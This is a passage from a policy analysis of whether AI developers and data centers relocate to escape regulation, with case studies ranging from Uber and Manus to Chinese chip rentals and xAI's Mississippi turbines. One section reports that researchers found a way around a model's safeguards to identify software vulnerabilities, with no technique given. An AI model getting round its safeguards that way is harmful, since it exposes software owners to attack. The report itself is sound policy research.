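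Hacker and colleagues call the provision controversial because it breaks with the principle that copyright stops at the border. It is also easier to challenge than the rest of the Act's scope, because the article requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a developer could argue that EU copyright law does not cover copying in Japan. The clear statement about foreign training is in the recital, which cannot create a duty by itself.

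Even if the courts accept the broader reading, the duty would not fully replace copyright law. The Commission enforces the duty, and the Act gives the newspaper no right to damages for copying that happened in Tokyo. A developer that trains abroad could therefore still avoid paying copyright owners, but it would keep its duties to the Commission.

### What a full move would achieve

Suppose a large developer moved its legal seat, staff and computers from San Francisco to Singapore but kept all its customers. Its duties under the EU, New York, South Korean and Chinese laws would stay the same. California would probably still require the safety plan and incident reports. American copyright law would not apply to copies the developer made for training after the move, but it would still apply to those already made in the United States. The developer would probably no longer owe its relocated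 staff California's whistleblower protection.

The developer could get the copyright saving by renting computers in Singapore, without most of this move. These AI laws therefore give it little reason to relocate hundreds of researchers, although lower taxes or cheap electricity might justify it.

Moving would matter more for a model that the developer uses only internally. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the state could do little to enforce this duty against a developer with no staff, computers or customers there. The EU's AI Act would not apply if the developer used the model only in Singapore and never offered it in the EU, and nobody in the EU used its output.

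## Developers that moved, threatened to move or were invited

In theory, a developer with customers everywhere gains little by relocating, but companies don't always act on a careful reading of the law. News reports describe several that moved, said they might, or were invited to. A case counts as successful regulatory arbitrage only if the company moved, did so because of a rule, and escaped that rule by moving.

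| Company | Did it move? | Was regulation the reason? | Did moving free it from the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2016 | Yes, its test cars | Yes | Yes, for tests in Arizona |
| Manus, 2025 | Yes, its base and key staff | Probably in part | Not from Chinese control |
| ClothOff | No known earlier home | Unproven | Still online in January 2026 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | No | – | – |
| OpenAI, 2023–2025 | No | – | – |

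Only Uber passes all three, and what it moved was a few cars.

### Uber's test cars

On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco, with an employee behind the wheel. California required a $150 permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, and permit holders had to report crashes and the occasions when a human had to take over. Uber refused to apply, arguing that a car with a person monitoring it was not autonomous under the law's definition. A week later the state revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and the next day Uber loaded them onto trucks bound for Arizona.

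Arizona required no special permit for self-driving tests. Its governor, Doug Ducey, had ordered state agencies in 2015 to support them, and he later welcomed Uber with "open arms and wide open roads".

The California permit and trucking 16 cars to the next state were both cheap. Uber's headquarters and most of its engineers stayed where they were. Fairly soon, Uber applied for the permit after all, and it received it in March 2017. A year later San Francisco was one of its five test locations, along with Pittsburgh, Toronto, and the Arizona cities of Tempe and Scottsdale.

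On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian because its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software labeled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path.

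The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to steer around the pedestrian, and then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried about false alarms, and it relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down, as she had been for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

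The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road while a television show played on her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures and the Arizona Transportation Department's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing causes, according to AZPM, an Arizona public broadcaster. Ducey's office said it would review the recommendations.

The evidence does not establish that Herzberg died because Uber escaped California's rules. California's permit required reports, but officials did not examine how the software classified pedestrians. By the time of the crash, Uber held that permit and was also testing in San Francisco. Reports of earlier crashes would have given little warning, because Uber's records showed 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving test cars in the previous 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had struck the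 test car.

A stricter regulator could have asked about the operators. Uber had cut the number in each car from two to one in late 2017 without needing outside approval. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* urged Arizona and other states to make developers apply before testing, with a plan for handling risks such as inattentive operators. It also urged the federal road safety regulator to require and evaluate safety self-assessments from developers. California's 2016 permit also fell short of this standard.

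Governor Ducey suspended Uber's tests in Arizona eight days after the crash, and Uber closed its testing operation there in May 2018. Herzberg died on an Arizona road and the governor had to answer to Arizona voters, whereas the *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its oil far from Liberia, its flag state. A race to the bottom may correct itself more readily when the lenient government's own residents get hurt, though Arizona acted only after a death.

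### Robotaxis since then

Testing driverless cars is easier to move than a taxi service. A company can collect driving data in Phoenix and use the resulting software elsewhere, but to sell rides in San Francisco it has to put cars on the city's streets. California's permits for driverless taxi services are therefore a condition of market access, and the main companies have treated them that way.

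Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, started its driverless service around Phoenix. It then went through California's longer approval process, which involves two state agencies, and made San Francisco and Los Angeles two of its main markets. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas.

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, turned to a more lenient state after California suspended its driverless permits in October 2023. One of its cars had dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and regulators accused the company of withholding part of the video. California's order did not stop Cruise from operating in Texas or Arizona, but the company halted its driverless cars everywhere within days. It returned to the road in 2024, starting in Phoenix with human drivers. Access to permissive states did not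 restore its reputation, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Tesla's case looks more like Uber's. It launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 began offering some rides there with no employee in the car. In the San Francisco area it kept a driver at the wheel because it had not obtained California's driverless permits. Regulation probably influenced the choice of Austin, but Tesla already had its headquarters and a large factory there. Texas also became less open in 2025, when it passed a law requiring state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles.

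### Manus and the old flag's consent

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing the web and writing reports. Butterfly Effect, the Chinese start-up behind it, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The move involved engineers as well as paperwork.

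Manus's reasons for moving are harder to establish. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that Manus raised $75 million from the American venture capital firm Benchmark in April 2025. American rules restrict investment in Chinese AI companies, and the US Treasury was reportedly looking into the deal. A Singaporean company could more easily take American money, use American models and sell to American customers. If those were the motives, Manus was mainly trying to avoid American restrictions on China. Nothing suggests that it left to avoid Chinese rules on AI safety.

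At first the move seemed to work. Meta bought Manus in late December 2025 for about $2 billion and promised that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. On 8 January the Chinese commerce ministry said it would look into the deal. In March the authorities called the two founders to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Reuters.

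On 27 April China's planning agency issued a one-line order to "prohibit foreign investment in Manus" and told the parties to withdraw from the deal (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Meta was American and Manus was Singaporean, so formally no Chinese company was being sold. Beijing evidently considered where the technology and the people had come from.

The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block* reported that the companies had several weeks to restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state. The unwinding took longer than that. Meta cut Manus staff off from its internal data systems at the start of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). On 11 August Manus told users that it was becoming independent again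 and would delete some users' data from its months under Meta. It said it had to do this "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world".

Meta may have obeyed to protect its advertising sales to Chinese businesses, which use Facebook and Instagram to reach customers abroad and provided about a tenth of its revenue in 2024. Beijing could not threaten to remove Meta's consumer apps because China already blocks them. The founders' position must also have made resistance unattractive.

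In shipping, an owner who wants to change flags normally needs a deletion certificate from the old registry to show that the ship has left it. Open registries issue these routinely, since owners would avoid a registry that trapped them. China in effect refused to issue one for Manus. The company had changed its legal seat and moved its work, but China still had power over the sale because it could stop the founders at an airport.

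This power has limits. China did not make Manus move back or shut down, and Manus kept serving foreign customers. Beijing acted because a strategic rival was buying technology with Chinese roots, and it might not go as far over an ordinary breach of its AI rules. Still, the case shows that a country of origin can exert considerable power over a company that has left, if it considers the matter important enough.

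### ClothOff

ClothOff is a "nudify" service, which uses AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude images without their consent. Its victims have included schoolchildren. It is harder to trace than a Chinese start-up with famous founders, and in that respect is closer to a substandard ship whose owner nobody can identify.

In 2024 the Guardian reported that it had traced payments to a company registered in London and found links to people in Belarus. In October 2025 a Yale Law School clinic sued on behalf of a New Jersey teenager whose classmates had used the service on a photograph of her when she was 14. The company named in the suit is registered in the British Virgin Islands. John Langford, one of the teenager's lawyers, told TechCrunch in January 2026 that they believed a brother and sister in Belarus ran it. No court had ruled on that allegation.

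The registration, the suspected operators and the victim were in three different jurisdictions, as a ship's registry, manager and crew can be. The lawyers' first difficulty was serving the defendants with court papers, which they were still trying to do months after filing.

On the three tests, though, ClothOff is not a clear case of arbitrage. It is not known to have moved from anywhere else. Sexual images of children are illegal in the British Virgin Islands too, so the operators probably did not pick the territory for lighter rules on what they do. Secrecy about owners seems a likelier attraction. This makes ClothOff more like a shadow tanker with a hidden owner than a Greek bulk carrier under the Liberian flag.

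Authorities have had more success with the intermediaries it uses. Italy's data protection authority ordered the company in October 2025 to stop processing Italian users' data. By January 2026 the big app stores had removed the app and most social media platforms had banned it, but people could still reach it on the web and through the messaging service Telegram. It probably lost users as a result. Its continued operation suggests that a small service with few assets and no reputation to protect can survive losing several intermediaries, which a company like Waymo could not.

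### The June 2026 order and Austria's invitation

In June 2026 Austria proposed bringing an American developer into the European Union, which has a more detailed AI law than the United States. Governments usually worry that a strict rule will drive developers toward a more lenient country.

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for selected organizations doing defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

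The government was concerned about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company was complying but disagreed that such a narrow flaw justified recalling a model. But Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an official who told Politico that the government had begged the company for hours to work with it first.

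European politicians were alarmed that Washington could cut off a service their companies and public bodies used. In a letter released on 28 June, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, asked the European Commission to explore the "strategic establishment and participation" of Anthropic in the EU. Pröll offered legal certainty, market access and capital. He did not explain in the letter how the arrangement would work, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) notes that the proposal could have meant anything from a European subsidiary to an equity stake.

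The order ended before anyone could test the idea. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also stops more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to certain future models for testing, faster warnings about misuse, and computing capacity for joint research.

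Anthropic freed itself from the order in 18 days by negotiating and making changes. Moving to Vienna would have taken far longer and might not have worked. The company's staff and most of its computers were in the United States, and sending the models to Europe for a European workforce to run would have given foreign nationals the access that the order prohibited. The order restricted who could use American technology, and the models would still have been American technology if Anthropic had moved its legal seat.

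Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, adds that a relocated developer would still depend on American suppliers of chips and cloud computing. By Toma's figures, the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's computing capacity for frontier AI, and American companies supply around 70 percent of Europe's cloud market. The US government could put pressure on any of these suppliers. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* calls Austria's plan unrealistic, partly because the Trump administration might retaliate. It also notes that American developers need European revenue, which gives Europe some leverage.

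The AI Act already covers the models that Anthropic sells in Europe, so the EU's rules were a smaller obstacle than they might seem. Pröll was offering protection from a sudden decision by another government. Some shipowners have changed flags for similar reasons, as American owners did early in the Second World War.

There is no sign that Anthropic took up the offer. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission said on 1 July it would "intensify" its discussions with the company, but these concerned access to Mythos for the EU's cybersecurity agency. At a European Parliament hearing two weeks later, an Anthropic employee stressed continued cooperation with the US government. One Dutch MEP concluded that the company "doesn't care about Europe", according to White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

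MEXC's *US export controls on AI backfire as Anthropic warns firms to leave*, an article on a cryptocurrency exchange's website, gives a more dramatic version, in which Anthropic publicly urged AI companies to consider relocating outside the United States. The article quotes no such statement, and a note at the end says that AI helped to produce it. Anthropic's statement of 12 June contains no such call. In it, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, through a fair and transparent process set out in law. In its post of 30 June, Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all the leading developers. Anyone collecting cases of regulatory flight from news searches would find the MEXC headline and could easily count Anthropic as a company that threatened to leave.

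### OpenAI's warnings

In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

Even taken at face value, this was a threat to give up customers. OpenAI was already based in San Francisco, and it had no European headquarters to move. What followed was expansion. It announced an office in Dublin that September and later opened others on the continent, and in July 2025 it said it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. (It has held back some products from Europe for a time, as other developers have.)

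In August 2024 OpenAI made a different argument against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for the largest models and allowed the state to sue over serious harm. It warned that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that it applied to anyone doing business in California, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. Wiener's argument was stronger on the developer's own duties. OpenAI's point about people is harder to dismiss, since an engineer may leave a place that feels hostile to the industry even if the law still applies to a company that moves. The governor vetoed the bill, so OpenAI's warning was never tested.

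In March 2025, OpenAI warned in its proposals for the White House's AI plan that China could benefit from regulatory "arbitrage" created by separate state laws in America, and from similar differences in copyright law. OpenAI worried that Chinese developers would face fewer rules than American ones and get ahead. This could happen without anyone relocating, so the complaint is more about unequal burdens than about developers leaving. The complaint applies to copyright and to research done inside a company. It is weaker for state laws that also cover Chinese models offered in the state, unless the state cannot enforce them.

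OpenAI came closest to threatening to relocate during a dispute over its corporate structure. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that its executives had discussed leaving California, where the attorney general was examining its plan to turn its business into a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. In October the attorney general allowed a revised plan and announced that the company had committed to staying in the state. By then California had also passed SB 53, a less strict successor to the bill OpenAI had opposed, and OpenAI did not leave over that law either.

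Some of these warnings may have been serious. SB 1047 never became law, and SB 53 requires less. The EU softened parts of its rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, after lobbying by OpenAI and many others. If a government drops or weakens a rule partly because it fears losing a company, the company stays and its threat looks empty in hindsight. Competition between ship registries can have the same effect, since a registry that cuts its fees to keep an owner records no departure.

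### What start-ups say they will do

The most cited evidence on small companies is a survey published in December 2022 by appliedAI, a German organization that promotes the use of AI, with several European start-up and AI associations. It covered 113 AI start-ups in the EU. Half of the start-ups expected the AI Act to slow innovation in Europe, and 16 percent said they were considering giving up AI development or moving outside the EU.

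That is about 18 companies, and the figure includes founders who would drop AI for another line of business rather than move elsewhere. The start-ups were also responding to a draft of the Act, and many may have overestimated how much it would affect them. A third expected their products to count as high-risk, whereas the Commission had assumed that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems would. Companies that felt strongly about the Act also had more reason to answer.

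Larger companies made similar predictions. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from firms including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed an open letter warning that the Act could push innovative companies to move their activities abroad. None of those three has moved its headquarters out of Europe since.

Bird, a Dutch firm that sells messaging software to businesses, told Reuters in February 2025 that it would move most of its operations to places such as New York, Singapore and Dubai. Its chief executive said it was leaving because hiring was difficult and European regulation would hold back innovation in AI. Bird probably passes the first test, and it partly passes the second. It does badly on the third, because the AI Act would still cover any AI product it sold to European customers. It may have gained from easier hiring or lighter employment law, but those are separate from the rules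 on AI.

### The companies nobody writes about

Bird's announcement made international news, but a Dutch software company that complied with the AI Act and stayed in the Netherlands would not have. Reporters have good reason to cover departures and threats, and lobbyists have good reason to repeat them, so press coverage will make moving look more common than it is. A handful of cases means little without knowing how many companies faced the same rule and stayed. California's permit system makes this unusually easy to check for self-driving cars. When Uber refused to apply for a testing permit in 2016 and left the state, around 20 companies already held one, including Google, Tesla and General Motors.

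News reports also miss some moves. A French founder who incorporates in Delaware before hiring anyone makes no announcement, and a survey of existing European start-ups would not include the company. The founder may want American investors, who often prefer Delaware companies, or may fear the AI Act, and may not be sure which mattered more. Such decisions could add up to more than all the publicized departures.

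Researchers who study shipping avoid much of this problem because ship registers record every change of flag. A researcher studying AI companies could start with appliedAI's 113 start-ups and look up where each is now registered, where its staff work, and whether it still sells in Europe. Comparing them with similar software companies that do not use AI would help separate the effect of the Act from the ordinary pull of American capital.

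## Data centers: is computing moving to escape rules?

A large data center is harder to hide than a change of legal seat because it shows up in satellite images and building permits. Researchers can therefore check where AI companies put their computers without relying on what the companies tell reporters.

### Where the large sites are

The research group Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centers, which in late November 2026 had a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing hardware. Most are in the United States, including fifteen in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa.

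The five largest AI data centers are all in the United States. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with a capacity of 1,246 megawatts. It belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the five sites with the most planned capacity, which are also all in the United States. The biggest of these is a Microsoft site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

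These are estimates, and about one in five is off by a factor of more than 1.4. Epoch includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States, which should lower the American share, but it relies on permits and company announcements, which may be harder to find in China. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) provides a check because it covers data centers of every kind. It attributes 45 percent of their electricity use in 2024 to the United States, 25 percent to China and 15 percent to Europe.

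The American lead looks larger in a count of data centers, which gives a small server hall the same weight as Colossus 2. Euronews (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the United States had 5,427 data centers in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country.

Europe's strict AI Act covers models sold in Europe wherever they run, so developers can't avoid it by moving their data centers abroad. The law therefore probably doesn't explain why Europe has few of the largest data centers while the United States, which has no comparable federal law, has most of them. California, home to most of the leading American developers, is also not among Epoch's top five states. Expensive electricity is a likelier reason than the state's SB 53, which applies wherever training takes place.

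Several other factors affect where companies build data centers. A site like Colossus 2 needs more power than the city of San Diego uses on average, and Epoch finds that many new sites are close to major power infrastructure and fiber networks. Many American states exempt data center equipment from sales tax. American export controls limit which countries can buy the best chips. The locations of customers and head offices also matter. TechRadar's *The US is now home to 15 of the world's 20 biggest* reports the research firm Synergy's finding that 62 percent of the companies running the largest cloud data centers have their headquarters in the United States.

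A map of data centers cannot show how much their locations are due to these attractions and how much to lighter regulation. Dates would help, because a company that was avoiding a rule should change its plans after the rule appears, while companies the rule does not cover should not. Companies' shortlists of possible sites would also help, but they are rarely published. The best comparison would be between neighboring places on the same electricity grid, with similar land prices and taxes, where only one had tightened its rules.

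Even then, a researcher would have to decide whether to count moves by a data center's owner or by its user. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI business as the owner of Colossus 1, the older Memphis site, and Anthropic as its user. A developer can change where its models run by leasing a data center instead of building one.

### Chinese companies and rented chips

Chinese companies provide the clearest case of computing that moved because of a rule. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China on security grounds, but Chinese companies can still rent the same chips in other countries and use them over the internet. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that this is legal under current US law because the controls apply to exporting a chip, not to using it remotely.

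The deals vary a lot in size. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips through a Japanese provider. The largest deal is ByteDance's plan to use about 36,000 chips in Malaysia, worth about $2.5 billion, according to W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). The word "deploys" in that headline is premature, since ByteDance's Malaysian partner said in March that it was operating hardware worth about $100 million, or 4 percent of the total.

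Even the full ByteDance cluster would be small by American standards. Each of its chips is somewhat more than twice as powerful as an H100, the older Nvidia chip that Epoch uses for comparison, so the cluster would have around 6 percent of Colossus 2's computing power. But Chinese companies have many such arrangements, and Tan expects much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years.

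TechSpot, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance steadily moved training to Southeast Asia after Washington tightened its chip export controls in April 2025. The timing suggests that the controls caused at least part of the shift. Both companies could have trained at home if they had been able to buy enough good chips.

This case passes the three tests that most of the corporate moves failed: the training moved, the rule was a main reason, and moving the training avoided the rule. But the rule was a third country's attempt to deny the companies chips, and it had nothing to do with AI safety. The companies were not trying to escape Chinese or Malaysian law, and Chinese law still applies to the chatbots they offer in China.

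Malaysia is also an odd match for Liberia. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* notes that in July 2025 the country began to require permits for moving advanced American chips onward. Malaysia also has attractions besides its rules. Two of the foreign sites that Epoch names are in the state of Johor, across a strait from Singapore, which stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022. That pause pushed construction into Johor, so regulation did move data centers there. But Singapore imposed the pause because data centers were using so much power and land, and shortages of both would have pushed some of them out anyway.

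Some in Congress want to close the gap. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, Asia Times reports. The act would let the government control remote use of chips the way it controls chip exports. A similar bill stalled in the Senate in 2024, and the new one had not become law when Tan wrote in May.

Tan points out that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States, where such rentals are also legal. Tan suspects that the companies currently prefer Southeast Asia because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States. If so, the companies are avoiding American surveillance as well as the chip controls, and a ban on foreign rentals could make it easier for the American government to monitor them.

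### Gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

A much shorter move involved xAI's electricity. In June 2024 the company began operating Colossus 1 in South Memphis, Tennessee. The grid could not supply enough power quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the turbines, says in *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) that xAI installed 35 of them without permits. After months of protest, the county granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines on 2 July 2025, and in December a county board upheld it six to one.

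That same July, an xAI subsidiary bought a site less than ten miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. On 29 July the Mississippi environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines there would not need air permits because they were "mobile", since they sat on trailers, and temporary, since each would stay for less than 12 months. The first three turbines arrived on 1 August.

| Date | Temporary turbines in Southaven |
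|---|---|
| October 2025 | 18 |
| January 2026 | 27 |
| May 2026 | 46 |
| June 2026 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 69 |

The NAACP, the American civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 under the federal Clean Air Act. According to its *Complaint* (2026), the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, and nine schools are within three miles of them. A permit would have required the best available pollution controls, which the NAACP estimates could cut nitrogen oxides by about 90 percent on the turbines that lack advanced controls.

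In June the Justice Department sided with the company and asked the court to dismiss the case, with support from a Pentagon official. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, urged action to "protect these vital state and national interests".

Judge Debra Brown refused the government's request on 19 October and xAI's on 30 October. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brown found the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. She accepted that the state regulator had told xAI otherwise, but held that this did not bind the court. The case continues, and the court has not yet decided on penalties or pollution controls.

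Mississippi has been replacing the exemption with a permit. In March 2026 it approved 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, and the state permit board upheld that decision after a hearing in November, according to Illan Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*. Because the permanent turbines are late, the state decided in July to let 13 of the temporary ones run beyond their original 12 months, three of them by up to five months, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026). The company says it is rapidly removing the temporary units and spending millions of dollars to reduce noise.

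*Addressing Regulatory Arbitrage in the AI Supply Chain* (Aguilar, 2026) calls xAI's expansion into Mississippi regulatory arbitrage. The timing fits, since xAI crossed the state line just as opposition in Memphis forced it to get permits. But Memphis had been lenient too. Tri-State Defender reports that more than 30 temporary turbines had run there under a 364-day exemption. The Southaven site had been a power plant, which is a good reason to put turbines there. The computing also stayed in Memphis, where Colossus 2 is located, and only its power supply is in Mississippi.

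xAI mainly gained time in Southaven, where it had turbines running months before the state issued a permit for the permanent ones. According to Epoch, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a developer that waited eight months for a permit could fall a full doubling behind.

The possible fines may not outweigh that advantage. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, so a single violation lasting a year could bring a fine of up to about $45 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the construction cost of the largest sites in the tens of billions. But if the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would exceed $1.2 billion a year.

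The pollution also drifts into Tennessee, whose residents cannot vote out the Mississippi officials who allowed it. They are in a similar position to the people of Brittany after the *Amoco Cadiz* spill, except that one federal law covers both states and lets them sue. A friendly state regulator and the support of the Justice Department did not protect xAI from such lawsuits.

### What voters did in November 2026

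Local governments in the United States can also refuse data centers. By CNBC's count, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers on 3 November 2026, most of which would restrict construction. Voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

Opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which a data center causes whether it runs a chatbot or a payroll system. These measures will probably move some projects to the next county. Such moves would be a response to regulation, but they would not change any duty a developer has regarding its models.

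Researchers could still use the votes to help answer the broader question by tracking applications for new data centers over the next few years, both in the places that voted and in their neighbors. Ideally, they would compare places where a restriction narrowly passed with places where one narrowly failed, but the industry won only one vote, so there may be too few narrow failures to study.

### Foreign law in a Saudi data center

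Saudi Arabia has proposed something that sounds much closer to a ship's flag. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would allow a data center on Saudi soil to operate under another country's law. A "hub" could be a whole data center or a physically separate part of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes three classes:

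- A private hub, which a foreign government runs for itself.
- An extended hub, which an authorized company runs for itself or its customers, under the law of the foreign country concerned.
- A virtual hub, which a Saudi service provider runs, with a foreign country having jurisdiction over the customers' data.

The private hub resembles an embassy, and lawyers call such arrangements "data embassies". Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement that lets Estonia keep government data in Luxembourg under Estonian control. The other two classes of hub go further because they could serve businesses.

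As with a ship, the owner, the physical object and the governing law could all be in different countries. A German company might rent computers in Riyadh from a Saudi provider and keep its data under German law.

But the purpose of Saudi Arabia's offer is nearly the opposite of a flag of convenience. Liberia attracted shipowners with its own law, which imposed few requirements, whereas Saudi Arabia is offering to set its law aside so that foreign customers can keep the law they already have. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* says the aim is to reassure investors that data in the kingdom can stay under the jurisdiction of its owners' home country. For a European customer, that would usually mean stricter data protection than it might expect in Saudi Arabia.

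In that respect, Saudi Arabia would be acting more like a port that agreed not to inspect certain ships than like an open registry. The arrangement could become a flag of convenience if a company could choose to be governed by the laws of a third country with lax rules. That would depend on which countries Saudi Arabia accepted and whether those countries agreed.

Saudi Arabia would also keep physical control. Its police could enter the building and its utilities could cut off the power, whatever the law promised. A foreign customer would have to trust the Saudi government not to do either, as diplomats trust their host governments.

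CMS's 2026 guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, notes that the kingdom had not enacted the bill and that, despite its name, the bill sets no rules for AI.

### HavenCo

In 2000 a group of mostly American entrepreneurs founded HavenCo to create a data haven on a Second World War anti-aircraft platform about seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it the independent Principality of Sealand. HavenCo promised to host almost anything there except child pornography, spam and hacking.

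James Grimmelmann, a law professor, tells HavenCo's story in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012). The company got enormous press coverage but only about a dozen customers, most of them online casinos. Its internet connection was poor, and running computers on a rusting platform with diesel generators was expensive. Co-founder Ryan Lackey left in 2002 after falling out with the Bates family, who took over the business. The website went offline in 2008.

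Sealand's legal position was also weak. No country recognizes it. In 1968 an English court declined to try a firearms case against the family because the platform was outside British waters. But in 1987 Britain extended those waters from three nautical miles to twelve, which put Sealand inside them.

Grimmelmann thinks HavenCo failed because it had too little law, not because outside governments destroyed it. Britain never raided the platform. HavenCo needed other countries to respect Sealand's independence and Sealand to honor its contracts. When the Bates family took control, Lackey had no independent court to turn to.

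Demand for the service was also low. Businesses with legal content could rent cheaper, faster servers on land, and those with illegal content gained little because their owners, staff and bank accounts were still in countries with working police forces. The few remaining customers were mainly businesses, such as casinos, that were legal in some places and banned in others.

HavenCo was one small company that started as the dot-com boom collapsed, so its failure does not prove that every data haven would fail. But its problems would be worse for AI. HavenCo needed power for a few racks of servers, while a large AI data center needs a power station and billions of dollars of chips. Investors are unlikely to put that much money where no reliable court would protect it.

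### Data centers at sea and in orbit

Several companies plan to put data centers on water or in space, usually to get power, cooling or room that is hard to find on land. Which country's law applies depends on exactly where the computers are.

| Location | Who has jurisdiction over the data center |
|---|---|
| In port or within 12 nautical miles of the coast | The coastal state |
| Fixed platform 12 to 200 nautical miles out | The coastal state |
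| Registered ship on the high seas | The flag state |
| Satellite | The state that registered it |

Most floating projects are in the top row. Nautilus, an American company, opened a data center on a barge in the port of Stockton, California, in 2021. In July 2025, the Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines agreed to work with Kinetics, part of a Turkish group that runs floating power stations. They aim to convert a used ship into a data center of up to 73 megawatts by 2027. These barges and ships stay near the shore because they need its power and cables, so the coastal state can regulate them much as it regulates a building.

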